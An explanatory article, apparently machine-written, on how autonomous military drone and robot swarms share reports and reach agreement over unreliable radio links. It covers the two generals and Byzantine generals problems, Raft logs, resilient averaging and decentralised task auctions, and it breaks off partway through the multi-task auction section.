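# How autonomous combat machines coordinate and agree over shared channels

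## What machines in a combat group share and must agree on

Armed forces are building groups of drones and ground robots that pursue a common task under human supervision. Military writers usually call such a group a swarm. The machines exchange reports by radio, divide the work among themselves, and act on orders that come from a person directly or through another machine. The subject draws on robotics, military thinking about command, and distributed computing, which studies how separate computers reach a common decision when messages between them are lost. Distributed computing matters here because no machine has complete information, and each works from its own copy of the others' reports, which differs from the copies the other machines have.

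### One report and one order

For example, four reconnaissance drones might search a river valley for vehicles. Each drone is one *unit* of the group. The *operator* is the person who gives the group its task and may approve or stop its actions. The operator sits several kilometres away, and only drone 3 has a direct radio link to the operator's station. The U.S. Army (2019) described much the same use when its engineers were studying robotic scouts, with data flowing back to soldiers, who send further instructions if needed.

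Drone 2's camera picks up a truck. Onboard software reduces the image to a short message containing the drone's number, the time, an object number, an estimated position, the label "truck" and a confidence level. Drone 3 relays the message to the operator. But drone 1 reported a truck forty seconds earlier at a position eighty metres away, so the shared picture now has two entries that may be the same vehicle.

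The operator sends back an order to keep the truck in view, without saying which drone should do it. Drones 1 and 2 each compute how far they would have to fly and post the distance. Drone 2 is nearer and takes the task. By then drone 1 has passed behind a ridge, which cuts its radio link for a few minutes. Nothing else has failed. Drone 1 has received the order but not drone 2's distance, so it flies to the truck as well. A minute later the operator calls the whole group home. Three drones turn back, but drone 1 doesn't receive the order and keeps circling the truck.

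### The group channel

The *group channel* is the shared network on which every member can post messages for the others. On a mesh radio network, each radio also relays its neighbours' traffic, so a message can cross the group in several hops. Engineers describe the network as a graph $G(t) = (U, E(t))$, where $U$ is the set of units and $E(t)$ is the set of links that work at time $t$. *CC-OPI* (2026), a study of drones in disaster areas, treats two drones as linked exactly when they are within a fixed radius $R_c$ of each other. Because the search area is large compared with $R_c$, the graph repeatedly splits into parts that cannot reach each other, and each such split is called a *partition*. The distance rule overstates connectivity because it ignores hills and jamming, which also cut links at short range. *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026),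 on drones run by small language models, likewise assumes that no drone ever has a complete or synchronised view.

Designers can respond by keeping the network connected at all times, scheduling meetings where units swap data, or letting units swap data whenever they happen to be in range. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025), which uses these three categories, notes that continuous links are key when a human operator has to stay in the loop. Requiring human approval therefore makes it harder to spread the group out.

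Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2023) built an opportunistic system, described in *Enabling Large-scale Heterogeneous Collaboration with Opportunistic Communications*. When two robots meet, one sends the other a list of six-byte headers, each giving a message's robot of origin, subject and time. The receiver compares the list with its own store and requests only newer messages. A drone can then carry messages from one ground robot to another that is far out of radio range. The robots' clocks need not match, because the software only compares timestamps from the same robot.

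A broadcast goes out once to every radio in range. Much robot software also sorts messages by subject, an arrangement called publish-and-subscribe. In ROS 2, a common open-source framework for programming robots, a program publishes data under a named topic, and every program that subscribes to that topic receives them. ROS 2's *About Topics* explains that the two sides find each other by the topic name. Developers then choose whether lost messages are sent again. According to ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings*, "reliable" delivery resends them, while "best effort" delivery does not, which suits sensor readings because the newest one matters most. A message can also have a lifespan, after which the software silently discards it. The publisher's and subscriber's settings must be compatible, so a subscriber that requires reliable delivery receives nothing from a best-effort publisher.

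*Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), by the Australian research group CSIRO Data61, describes the same choice in a working robot team. The group entered the team in an underground search competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The system could tolerate losing status reports and camera images, but pieces of map and records of detected objects had to get through. Each robot therefore stored these on disk and periodically broadcast a list of what it had, so that its neighbours could request whatever they lacked.

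The messages fall into a few types. The contents below combine three sources: the CSIRO team's task auctions; the *Command Protocol* of MAVLink, a message format for small drones; and *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023), which sets out a British defence standard for networked sensors.

| Message | Typical contents |
|---|---|
| Position | Sender, time, coordinates, field of view |
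| Health | Battery level, faults, current mode |
| Detected object | Sender, time, object number, location, type, confidence |
| Claimed task | Task, claiming unit, size of its bid |
| Order | Issuer, addressee, region to watch or action to take |
| Acknowledgement | Acceptance or refusal, reason, progress |

SAPIENT sends all messages through a central hub with a database rather than over a mesh, so it shows what information machines need to exchange but not how they can coordinate without a centre. The UK government's guidance page, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, describes it as the Ministry of Defence's standard for counter-drone systems and the future basis of a NATO standard.

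Devices send regular health messages, so a missing message can signal a problem. ArduPilot's *MAVLink Basics* describes how each device on a drone that uses MAVLink sends a "heartbeat" once a second. A SAPIENT hub closes the connection to any sensor that has sent neither a status report nor a detection for sixty seconds. For commands, a MAVLink ground station repeats each one until it receives a reply or reaches a set number of attempts. The reply "accepted" means only that the command is valid and that the drone will try to carry it out; a long task needs further replies to report progress and completion. Until a reply arrives, the operator cannot tell whether the command or the acknowledgement was lost, and the drone may already be acting on the command. The best-known impossibility proof about unreliable channels starts from this uncertainty.

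### Facts, assignments and orders

The machines in a group can all agree on whether two reports describe the same truck and still be wrong. Message formats give little help. Under SAPIENT, each sensor assigns its own object numbers, and a sensor that cannot link successive sightings gives each one a new number, so a single truck may be recorded ten times. At one competition event, the CSIRO team's ground robots sent 13.3 detections a minute in the first run, more than the operator could handle. The robots already had software that treated a sighting within about a metre of a known object as the same object, which had cut one robot's reports by 70%. That rule suits a stationary object, such as a rucksack on a tunnel floor, but a moving truck travels a metre in a fraction of a second, so the rule could count it as a new object at each sighting.

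Comparing sightings from different robots also requires a common map. Each CSIRO robot computed its own map from the data it had received, in the order it arrived, and the team had no formal guarantee that the maps would match. In practice, the maps were close enough when all the robots started in the same place.

Assignments have no single right answer. Either drone could have watched the truck, as long as both agreed on which one would. Deciding which unit does which task, without two units taking the same one by mistake, is called *task allocation*. The CSIRO robots broadcast their bids and all applied the same rule to pick the winner. When bids didn't arrive, two robots could set off on the same task, or a robot could give up a task without the others learning of it. The team found that this was less of a problem than it might have been, because robots competing for a task are usually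 close enough together to be in radio contact.

An *order* binds because of who issued it, so agreement among the units cannot replace it. If three drones out of four agree to attack something, they have an assignment but no order. The questions to settle are whether the sender has authority, whether the instruction is still current, and what it overrides. Existing protocols answer these questions piecemeal. In the MAVLink message set, a ground station can request control of a drone and receive the refusal "already under control". SAPIENT lets an operator override the decision-making software, for instance where a person must control an effector (a device, such as a jammer, that acts on a target). The ROS 2 documentation warns that a program which restarts may receive outdated requests and act on them if the network has kept them.

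*Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026), a design for search and rescue, gives each subgroup a copy of a shared task board and has any part cut off by a network partition elect its own leader, so that the parts can keep working while separated. When two parts reconnect, the group has two leaders and needs a rule for whose instructions stand.

In computer science, a group has reached *consensus* when all its working members hold the same value, plan or assignment. Consensus should have *validity*, meaning that the agreed value is acceptable, for instance because a working member proposed it, and *liveness*, meaning that the group does reach a decision. Many methods make a decision binding only when a *quorum*, a set number of members, has agreed to it. If a group of six requires four and a ridge splits it three and three, neither half can decide anything.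 Dropping the requirement lets both halves decide, perhaps differently. A *Byzantine unit*, which may behave in any way because of a fault or capture, is worse than a silent member. It may send one position for the truck to drone 1 and another to drone 3.

### Four ways of arranging command

Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, sorted the possible command arrangements into four types, from most to least centralised. A scenario from the US Army Research Laboratory illustrates these arrangements. In the scenario, from *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016), an infantry platoon clears a building, moves on, and leaves a few small robots behind to guard it.

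Under central control, the units send their information to one planner, which gives each of them a task. In the guarded building, a "chief robot" would do this, sending one robot to patrol the second floor and another to watch the front yard, and revising the plan as reports came in. Under hierarchical control, squad-level controllers direct the individual units and take direction from controllers above them. A machine or program in that middle position is an *intermediate controller*. Under coordination by consensus, units decide through votes or auctions. In an auction, two robots that meet at a stairwell might estimate the effort of patrolling it at 15.3 and 12.7, and the one with the lower estimate takes the job. Under emergent coordination, each robot reacts to its neighbours or to traces they have left, without voting or bidding. A patrol pattern results when each robot heads for whichever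 spot has gone longest without a visit.

Scharre argues that each arrangement gains some qualities by giving up others. A central or hierarchical planner can reach a good plan quickly, but it needs high bandwidth to collect data and send back instructions. Votes and auctions need less bandwidth but take repeated rounds. Units that coordinate only by watching one another send no communications for an enemy to jam. An enemy also cannot cripple or hijack a decentralised group by capturing a central controller, but the group's specific actions are harder to predict.

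This account describes decentralised groups as both slow and fast because it uses "speed" for two things. A group may need many rounds of messages to converge on the best overall plan, but a single unit can react to something unexpected at once, without waiting for the others. Which kind of speed matters more depends on how fast the situation changes.

Predictability matters most to the person in charge, and on that measure Young and Kott favoured the chief robot. A commander can follow, amend and approve its plan, whereas they judged auctions harder to understand and emergent behaviour difficult to direct. But they doubted that a chief robot could keep planning over the unreliable radio links inside buildings. These are expert judgements. *Swarm Robotics*, a United Nations study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), also relies on expert judgement, not experiments, to rank similar arrangements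 for resilience, predictability, speed and two other attributes.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli drew a useful distinction between how orders enter a group and how its units then coordinate. A group can take its orders through one leader and still share its data by consensus. They also described how a centralised group might survive the loss of its controller by having the robot with the lowest tail number, or the one flying highest, take over. Either rule requires the surviving robots to agree on which of them remain, and they may not agree if the network is partitioned. Scharre favoured mixtures, in which a group plans centrally while it has bandwidth and makes decisions locally when bandwidth is lost.

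### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every possible run of a system, including runs nobody thought to test, as long as its assumptions hold. Typical assumptions are that at most a certain number of units are faulty, or that messages eventually arrive. Measurements are needed to tell whether a radio in a particular valley meets them.

Simulation lets researchers vary one thing at a time and try groups they could not afford to build. Cladera and colleagues used one drone and three ground robots in the field, and simulated teams of up to two drones and ten ground robots. In simulations with one drone and a 30-metre radio range, increasing the number of ground robots from three to ten raised the share of goals reached from 40% to 93%, but also raised the average wait for a message from 0.36 to 3.21 seconds. The accuracy of these figures depends on the simulated radio, which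 drew on field data.

In the field, all but seven of 1,720 exchanges between the robots ran to completion, partly because the robots started an exchange only when the signal was already strong. Trials are most valuable for revealing faults that nobody modelled. The CSIRO robots drove over their own relay radios and damaged them, and one wrong height in a configuration file caused trouble with low-hanging lamps. But the organisers choose the ground and seldom supply an opponent who is trying to win. Young and Kott complained that most research on robot patrols left out any intruder clever enough to study the patrol and evade it.

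Combat involves an opponent, jamming and losses, but it rarely produces a record of the messages the machines exchanged. The reports often come from the army that used the machines or the company that sells them. How machines move is also poor evidence of how they coordinate. The 1,218 drones in Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics moved as one, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that an external computer commanded each drone and the drones made no decisions. Footage of twenty drones arriving over a target together is equally consistent with an auction among the drones, a squad-level controller, or twenty preloaded flight plans.

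## What can be proved about agreement over an unreliable channel

Drone 1 kept circling the truck because the ridge blocked the recall order. The operator could have asked for an acknowledgement, but the ridge would have blocked that message too. Computer scientists proved in the 1970s that no scheme of acknowledgements, however long, can make both ends of an unreliable link certain that they will act together.

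### The two generals

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives the standard version of the problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by messenger. The crossing takes an hour, and the enemy may capture the messenger. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will.

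General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A can't tell that it arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. The acknowledgement also arrives, but B can't tell that it did, and B knows that A won't attack without it. So A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and the exchange never ends.

To prove that no number of messages is enough, suppose that some plan works, and choose the one that needs the fewest deliveries. The sender of its last message attacks without knowing whether that message arrived, because no reply comes back. Neither general may attack alone, so the receiver must attack too, whether or not the message arrives. The last message therefore makes no difference, and the plan would work with one delivery fewer, which contradicts the assumption that it needs the fewest. That leaves only a plan with no deliveries, under which B never hears of the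 attack. So under any plan that rules out a lone attack, nobody ever attacks, even when every messenger gets through. Halpern and Moses show that the generals can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will.

*What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026) dissents, arguing that the result depends on treating each message as a separate one-way act. If the basic step were a two-way transaction that either completes for both sides or leaves both unchanged, a completed transaction would establish agreement. That is correct, but radio doesn't provide such a step. Two drones would have to build it from transmissions, any of which can fail, and if the link drops at the wrong moment, one drone may count the transaction as complete while the other does not.

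The proof still allows a high probability of success, and the usual way to achieve it is to resend the message. If five copies are sent, each with an independent 30% chance of being lost, all five will be lost about once in 400 attempts. But losses behind a ridge aren't independent, because the ridge that blocks the first copy also blocks the other four. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* similarly argues that the chance of losing a message is often hard to characterise in the situations the puzzle represents.

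A deadline with a default action works better here because it needs no message at the critical moment. Suppose the drones' order is to watch the truck until 14:20 and then fly home unless a renewal arrives. An operator who wants drone 1 back stops sending renewals, and drone 1 turns for home at 14:20 by its own clock, even if the ridge blocks its radio. This is consistent with Halpern and Moses's proof that, where messages may fail, a fact can become common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on indefinitely) only if it would have become so with no messages delivered. With a shared clock, a return time fixed in advance meets this condition, but a later change of plan does not.

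The operator can count on drone 1 returning unless it receives a renewal, but cannot be sure that it will stay after a renewal is sent. Designers therefore have to choose which risk to accept. If drones go home by default, an enemy can end the mission by jamming the radio, whereas a drone that carries on by default may act on an order that the operator has already withdrawn.

### An order that passes through a faulty unit

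In the two generals problem, the generals trust each other, but their messages may be lost. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) instead assumes that messages always arrive but some of the generals are traitors. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and a solution must meet two conditions.

1. All working lieutenants follow the same order.
2. If the commander is working properly, they follow the order that the commander sent.

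In the valley, drone 3 acts as the commander because it relays the operator's orders to the others. Suppose it can send either "stay" or "return", and that one unit in the group is Byzantine.

With three units there is no solution. Suppose drone 3 works properly and sends "stay" to drones 1 and 2, but drone 2 is Byzantine and tells drone 1 that it received "return". The second condition requires drone 1 to stay. Now suppose instead that drone 3 is Byzantine and sends "stay" to drone 1 and "return" to drone 2, which truthfully reports "return" to drone 1. Drone 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so it must stay in the second case too. By the same argument, drone 2 must return whenever drone 3 sends it "return". In the second case, then, drone 1 stays and drone 2 returns, which breaks the first condition.

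A fourth unit solves the problem. Drone 3 sends its order to drones 1, 2 and 4, which takes three messages. Each of them then relays what it received to the other two, which takes six more. Each now holds three reports and follows the majority. If an expected report doesn't arrive, the drone counts it as "return", the default.

| Byzantine unit | Drone 1 holds | Drone 2 holds | Drone 4 holds | Result |
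|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 4, which relays "return" after receiving "stay" | stay, stay, return | stay, stay, return | (does not matter) | Drones 1 and 2 stay |
| Drone 3, which sends "return" to drone 2 only | stay, return, stay | stay, return, stay | stay, return, stay | All three stay |

When drone 3 is Byzantine, the relays ensure only that the three working drones vote on the same list, and nobody can tell what the "right" order was.

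In general, $N$ units can tolerate $B$ Byzantine ones only if $N \geq 3B + 1$. Lamport and colleagues derive this from the three-unit case. If six units could cope with two Byzantine members, three units could each simulate two of the six and cope with one Byzantine member, which is impossible. Approximate agreement requires just as many units, for example when they only have to act within ten minutes of one another.

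The number of messages the relaying method sends rises quickly with the number of Byzantine units it must tolerate. Tolerating two takes seven members, and the method then sends 6, 30 and 120 messages in its three rounds, though units can bundle many of these together. No method can use fewer rounds, because exact agreement with $B$ Byzantine units takes at least $B + 1$, a classical result that Anand and Pappas (2026) restate in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*.

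A radio broadcast makes contradictory orders harder to send, because every unit in range hears the same transmission. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) therefore assumes a milder kind of attacker, suited to broadcast networks. But members of a mesh often hear one another only through relays, and a relay can change what it passes on. Lamport and colleagues also warn that even over a shared medium, a faulty sender can send a signal so marginal that some receivers read it as 0 and others as 1.

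### What signatures change

The three-unit case fails because drone 1 cannot check drone 2's account of what drone 3 sent. A digital signature makes the check possible. The sender attaches data that only the holder of its secret key can produce and that any unit can verify. If drone 3 signs both "stay" and "return", drones 1 and 2 exchange the signed copies, and each has proof that drone 3 contradicted itself. Both apply the same fixed rule to the pair of orders, such as "if in doubt, return". If drone 3 signed only "stay", drone 2 cannot produce a "return" with drone 3's signature.

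Lamport and colleagues show that a group using signatures can cope with any number of Byzantine members. Signatures also reduce the damage from lost links. Without them, a broken link between two units looks the same as a broken unit, so a group of four that can tolerate one fault can tolerate no more once it has lost contact with drone 1. When messages are signed, a broken link only removes one route, and an order still gets through as long as some chain of working units connects the sender and receiver. The method still needs $B + 1$ rounds.

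An enemy who records a signed "return" order could transmit it again the next day, and the signature would still be valid. Orders therefore need sequence numbers. A signature shows only which key produced it, so an enemy who captures a drone with its key intact can sign any message as that drone. If the enemy captures the operator station's key, the group cannot use cryptography to tell false orders from real ones.

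### When silence could mean a slow unit or a dead one

The relaying methods need a time limit so that a unit knows when to stop waiting and apply the default. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) studied agreement without a time limit in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*. They assumed that every message arrives exactly once and that no unit sends anything false. But messages can take any length of time, the units have no synchronised clocks, and one unit may stop without warning. They proved that no deterministic method can guarantee that the group ever decides under these conditions.

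The proof first shows that the votes alone do not always fix the outcome. If four drones must settle on "stay" or "return", sets of their votes can be lined up from all "return" to all "stay", with one drone's vote changing at each step. If the votes alone always fixed the outcome, it would have to flip somewhere along the line, between two sets that differ only in one drone's vote, say drone 2's. But if drone 2 is silent from the start, the others see the same thing in both cases and must reach the same decision, so in at least one case the votes had not fixed the outcome.

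The longer part of the proof shows that the group can stay undecided. Whenever both outcomes are still possible, messages can be delivered in an order that includes the oldest waiting message and leaves both outcomes possible. Repeating this produces an endless run in which every message arrives, no unit stops, and the group never decides. Such a run is possible even if the group only has to tolerate one failure.

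The theorem rules out a guarantee that the units will reach a decision, but they stay undecided forever only if delays keep falling in the wrong pattern. Fischer and colleagues wrote that such problems may still have practical solutions. A method can use random choices to reach a decision with probability 1, or engineers can assume some limit on delays. The same paper gives a method that always reaches a decision, provided that more than half the units are alive at the start and none stops while the method runs. The theorem also allows methods that prevent contradictory decisions, so designers can require this and accept that units may sometimes have to wait.

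### Keeping one list of orders

Most systems make that choice with a quorum. If a decision needs a majority, two contradictory decisions would need two majorities, and any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. In a group of five, for example, any two sets of three overlap. Only one decision can pass as long as the shared member doesn't back both.

Because a Byzantine member might do so, the quorum must be larger. With $3B + 1$ units and a quorum of $2B + 1$, any two quorums share at least $B + 1$ members, at least one of which is working. For four units and one fault, the quorum is three.

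The units in a group receive a series of orders and must carry them out in the same sequence, so agreeing on a single order is seldom enough. The usual solution is a log, a numbered list of orders that each unit keeps a copy of. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduces Raft, a widely used method for keeping these copies identical.

Raft divides time into numbered terms, with at most one leader in each. The leader receives new orders, adds them to its own log and sends them to the others. Once a majority has stored an order from the current term, the leader counts it as committed, and units can then carry it out. The leader keeps resending orders to units that don't reply. It also sends regular heartbeats. A unit that hears none for a while raises the term number and asks the others for votes. Each unit can vote only once per term, and it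 refuses any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. Since a committed order is in a majority of logs, and a winner needs votes from a majority, every new leader already has all the committed orders.

Suppose a group of five splits into three and two, with the leader on the smaller side. The leader can still record new orders, but only two units store them, which is too few to commit them, so no unit carries them out. The three units on the other side stop receiving the leader's heartbeats, elect a new leader for a higher term and continue. When the link returns, the old leader receives the higher term number, steps down and replaces its uncommitted orders with those from the larger side.

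When the network splits, the operator's radio may reach only the smaller side, a problem that a data centre doesn't have. The larger side can then commit orders but has nobody entitled to issue them, and the smaller side can't commit the orders it receives from the operator. Raft determines which orders are in the log and in what sequence, but it doesn't give any unit the authority to command.

Raft would not have brought drone 1 home either. With four drones, a majority is three, so drones 2, 3 and 4 could have committed the recall and left while drone 1, whose list ended one entry earlier, kept circling. That outcome is consistent with Raft's guarantee, which is only that no two units carry out different orders at the same position in the list. The operator would also need an expiry time on the original order.

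*DiRAC* (Mittal et al., 2025), a Raft-inspired design for warehouse robots, likewise puts consistency ahead of availability. A local leader moves the robots from one shared time step to the next, collects their acknowledgements, and marks a robot as dead if it doesn't respond in time. When the robot returns, a recovery routine brings it up to date. Mittal and colleagues accepted that the robots may have to wait, because acting on old information could cause collisions. A fixed-wing drone can't stop safely and wait as a warehouse robot can, so its designers must also specify what it does in the meantime.

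### Agreeing on a number

For some questions a group needs a common number, such as the truck's position along a road. Here units can use *averaging consensus*. In each round, every unit replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and those it receives:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t), \qquad w_{ij} \geq 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is unit $i$'s value in round $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight unit $i$ gives to unit $j$. If the network stays connected, the values converge without a leader or a vote.

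One unit that never updates its estimate is enough to make averaging fail. Suppose four working units put the truck at 100, 104, 106 and 110 metres, while a fifth always reports 500. If each working unit averages all five reports with equal weights, the working units move to 184 metres after one round and 247 after two, and eventually converge on 500.

In the standard defence, each unit sorts the values it holds, drops the $B$ highest and the $B$ lowest, and averages the rest. With $B = 1$, a unit that holds 100, 104, 106, 110 and 500 drops 100 and 500 and gets an average of 106.7. The Byzantine unit can do more harm by sending 500 to two of the working units and 0 to the other two. Those that receive 0 drop it along with 110 and get an average of 103.3. The working units, which started up to 10 metres apart, are now up to 3.3 metres apart. If the Byzantine unit does the same in the next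 round, the gap shrinks to 1.1 metres.

No unit has to work out which member is faulty, and the result stays between the lowest and highest starting values of the working units. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) states both points for a common version of the filter, in which each unit always keeps its own value. A false value inside that range can still pass the filter. If the fifth unit reports 109, the filter drops 100 and 110 and keeps 109. Anand and Pappas, who tried such filters on language models, say that a more careful attacker could get false values through in this way.

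The filter also needs a well-connected network. Imagine three drones on each side of a ridge, each with links to the other two on its side and one link across. The drones on one side all hold 100, and those on the other all hold 200. With $B = 1$, every drone discards the one value it receives from across the ridge as extreme, so the two sides never agree, even though all six drones are working perfectly. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) shows that the same deadlock can occur in networks with far more links.

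A property called robustness prevents it. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of units, at least one group contains a unit with $r$ or more links to units outside that group. The filter works if the network is $(2B + 1)$-robust and no unit has more than $B$ bad neighbours. If each unit has at most one bad neighbour, a 3-robust network is enough, and five units form one when each can hear all the others. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) notes that such conditions may be hard to meet in practice. The guarantee that *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) relies on assumes a sufficiently robust network at all times, so moving robots have to meet the conditions continuously.

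Averaging works only for quantities where a value in the middle makes sense. If one truck is at 100 metres and another is at 900, their average position is an empty stretch of road at 500. A group also can't average "stay" and "return", or the assignments of two drones, so it needs a vote or a bidding rule to agree on tasks.

### Where a battlefield breaks the assumptions

Each tool gives a different guarantee and relies on different conditions.

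| Tool | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Order with an expiry time | The unit stops by a set time, even without a message | Clocks that roughly agree |
| Voting on relayed orders | Working units follow the same order | $N \geq 3B + 1$; every message arrives in time; receivers can identify the sender |
| Signed relays | Working units follow the same order, with any number of Byzantine units | Secret keys; known delays; a chain of working units between any two |
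| Raft log | No two units carry out different orders at the same position in the list | Units fail only by stopping; progress needs a majority in contact |
| Trimmed average | Working units' values converge within their starting range | At most $B$ bad values at each unit; a robust network |

A majority is counted from a list of members, but in combat the survivors often can't tell a destroyed drone from one behind a hill. If a Raft group of five loses three members at once, the remaining two can't commit anything. They can't vote to shrink the group either, because Raft requires a majority of the old membership to approve the change. If the losses come one at a time, the group can remove each lost unit from the list before the next loss, as long as it concludes in time that the unit is gone. Removing a unit that is only out of contact creates another problem, because that unit still holds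 its old orders.

How long a unit must wait before it acts depends on the radio. Under the signed method with at most one Byzantine unit, the wait is five seconds if messages take at most two seconds and clocks differ by at most half a second. That wait is bearable, but drone 1 was out of contact for minutes, much longer than the two-second delay assumed here.

Raft's designers recommend setting the wait before an election to about ten times what a leader needs to reach the others and hear back. That exchange took around 15 milliseconds on their servers, and they advise waiting 150 to 300 milliseconds. Cladera and colleagues simulated ten ground robots that waited over three seconds on average for a message. By the same rule, those robots would need to wait half a minute or more before replacing a lost leader. A shorter wait would cause needless elections, but it wouldn't let two leaders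 commit conflicting orders, because Raft's consistency doesn't depend on timing.

All the methods for tolerating Byzantine units assume a limit on how many there are. Designers usually justify this limit by treating faults as rare and independent. A group of seven units can tolerate two Byzantine ones. If each unit has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that three or more fail is about 0.4%. But if all seven run the same software, and there is a 5% chance that one flaw or one false navigation signal affects all of them, the chance is at least 5%. An opponent looks for such shared weaknesses. An attacker may also move from one unit to another. *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020) shows that a filter designed for a fixed set of bad units can then fail, even if the number at any one moment stays within the limit.

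Even when every assumption holds, the proofs don't show that the agreed content is correct. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor may supply meaningless data, and that their method ensures only that all the working machines use the same data. If every drone's software labels an ambulance as an army truck, the group can agree on "army truck" even though no member is Byzantine and no message is lost. The proofs don't show that an order is legal either. They define a "loyal" lieutenant as one that follows the procedure, so if the operator orders an attack on the ambulance, a correct protocol delivers that order unchanged to every working unit.

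## How units divide tasks by auction without an auctioneer

Units can divide tasks by bidding for them, since assignments can't be averaged. In an ordinary auction, bidders send their offers to an auctioneer, who names the winner. If one machine played that role in combat, losing it would stop the auction. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes an auction that doesn't need an auctioneer. Each unit keeps its own list of the highest bids it has received, swaps lists with its neighbours, and works out from the merged list whether it has won.

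The method has two versions. In the consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA), each unit takes at most one task, and in the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), it can take several. Both come from *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment* (Brunet, 2008), an MIT thesis on search-and-track missions. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) adapts CBAA to match weapons with targets, one weapon to each target, though the winner still needs an order before it may fire.

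### One task per unit

Unit $i$ gives each task $j$ a score $c_{ij}$, which is higher if the unit could do the task better, for instance because it is closer. It also records the highest bid it has made or received for each task, $y_{ij}$, and which unit made that bid. All the bids start at zero. The units then repeat two steps.

In the bidding step, a unit that has no task looks only at tasks where its own score beats the highest bid on its list. Among these it picks the one with its highest score:

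$$J_i = \arg\max_j\, h_{ij}\,c_{ij}, \qquad h_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_{ij} > y_{ij} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It writes that score into its list and puts itself down as the winner. If it can't beat any bid, it doesn't bid.

In the agreement step, each unit sends its list to its direct neighbours $N_i$ and keeps the largest bid for each task:

$$y_{ij} \leftarrow \max_{k \in N_i \cup \{i\}} y_{kj}$$

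If the merged list has a higher bid for the unit's own task, the unit gives up the task and bids again in the next round. A fixed rule, such as "the lower unit number wins", breaks ties.

For example, suppose three robots have to cover three observation points. Robot 2 can reach both of the others by radio, but robots 1 and 3 can't reach each other. Their scores are:

| | Point A | Point B | Point C |
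|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Robot 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Robot 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Robots 1 and 2 both bid on A, and robot 3 bids on B. The table below follows each robot's list of the highest bids it knows of for A, B and C, in that order.

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, after bidding | 9, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0 |
| Round 1, after the exchange | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 0 | 8, 6, 0 |
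| Round 2, after bidding | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 1 | 8, 6, 0 |
| Round 2, after the exchange | 9, 6, 1 | 9, 6, 1 | 9, 6, 1 |

After the first exchange, robot 2 has lost A to robot 1. Its score of 2 for B is lower than robot 3's 6, so it bids 1 on C. After the second exchange, all three lists match. Robot 1 goes to A, robot 3 to B and robot 2 to C, for a total score of 16.

The best possible total is 20, with robot 1 at B, robot 2 at A and robot 3 at C. A controlling machine with all nine scores could find this assignment by comparing the six possible ones. The auction doesn't reach this total because robot 1 takes A for one extra point, even though it has a good alternative and robot 2 doesn't.

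Now suppose the link between robots 1 and 2 is down from the start. Robot 1 bids 9 on A, receives no lists and keeps the task. Robot 2 bids 8 on A. It receives only robot 3's list, which has no bid for A, so it also keeps the task. Robot 3 takes B. All three robots have followed the rules, but two go to A and none goes to C. If the link had failed one exchange later, robot 2 would already have received the bid of 9 and would have gone to C. If the link comes back, the next exchange removes the duplicate assignment, but by then robot 2 may have driven most of the way to A. Simulation studies such as *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) measure the effects of such losses.

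### Agreeing on bids, not on the whole picture

The units could instead first agree on the data the plan depends on, such as their positions, fuel and detected objects, and then each compute the same plan. But if their data differ even slightly, their plans may conflict. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, point out that reaching this agreement can take a long time and often means sending large amounts of data. An auction list needs little more than a bid, a name and a time for each task, however detailed the map each unit uses to score tasks.

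The drones in the valley reported the truck at positions eighty metres apart. In an auction, each drone could compute its score from its own estimate of the truck's position. The scores would be slightly wrong, and the drone farther from the truck might win, but only one drone would go.

This tolerance doesn't extend to the list of tasks. If the shared picture contains the same truck twice, the auction treats it as two tasks and correctly sends a drone to each. The units can disagree about where a task is, but each task number must refer to the same thing for all of them.

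### Several tasks per unit

In CBBA, each unit builds a *bundle*, a list of tasks in the order in which it added them. It adds one task at a time, and its bid for a task is the amount by which that task would raise its total score:

$$c_{ij}(b_i) = S_i(b_i \oplus j) - S_i(b_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is the bundle so far, $b_i \oplus j$ is the bundle with task $j$ added, and $S_i$ is the score of the unit's planned route through those tasks. The unit tries the new task at each position along the route and uses the best position. It keeps adding tasks until the bundle is full or it has no winning bids left. Then the units exchange lists as before.

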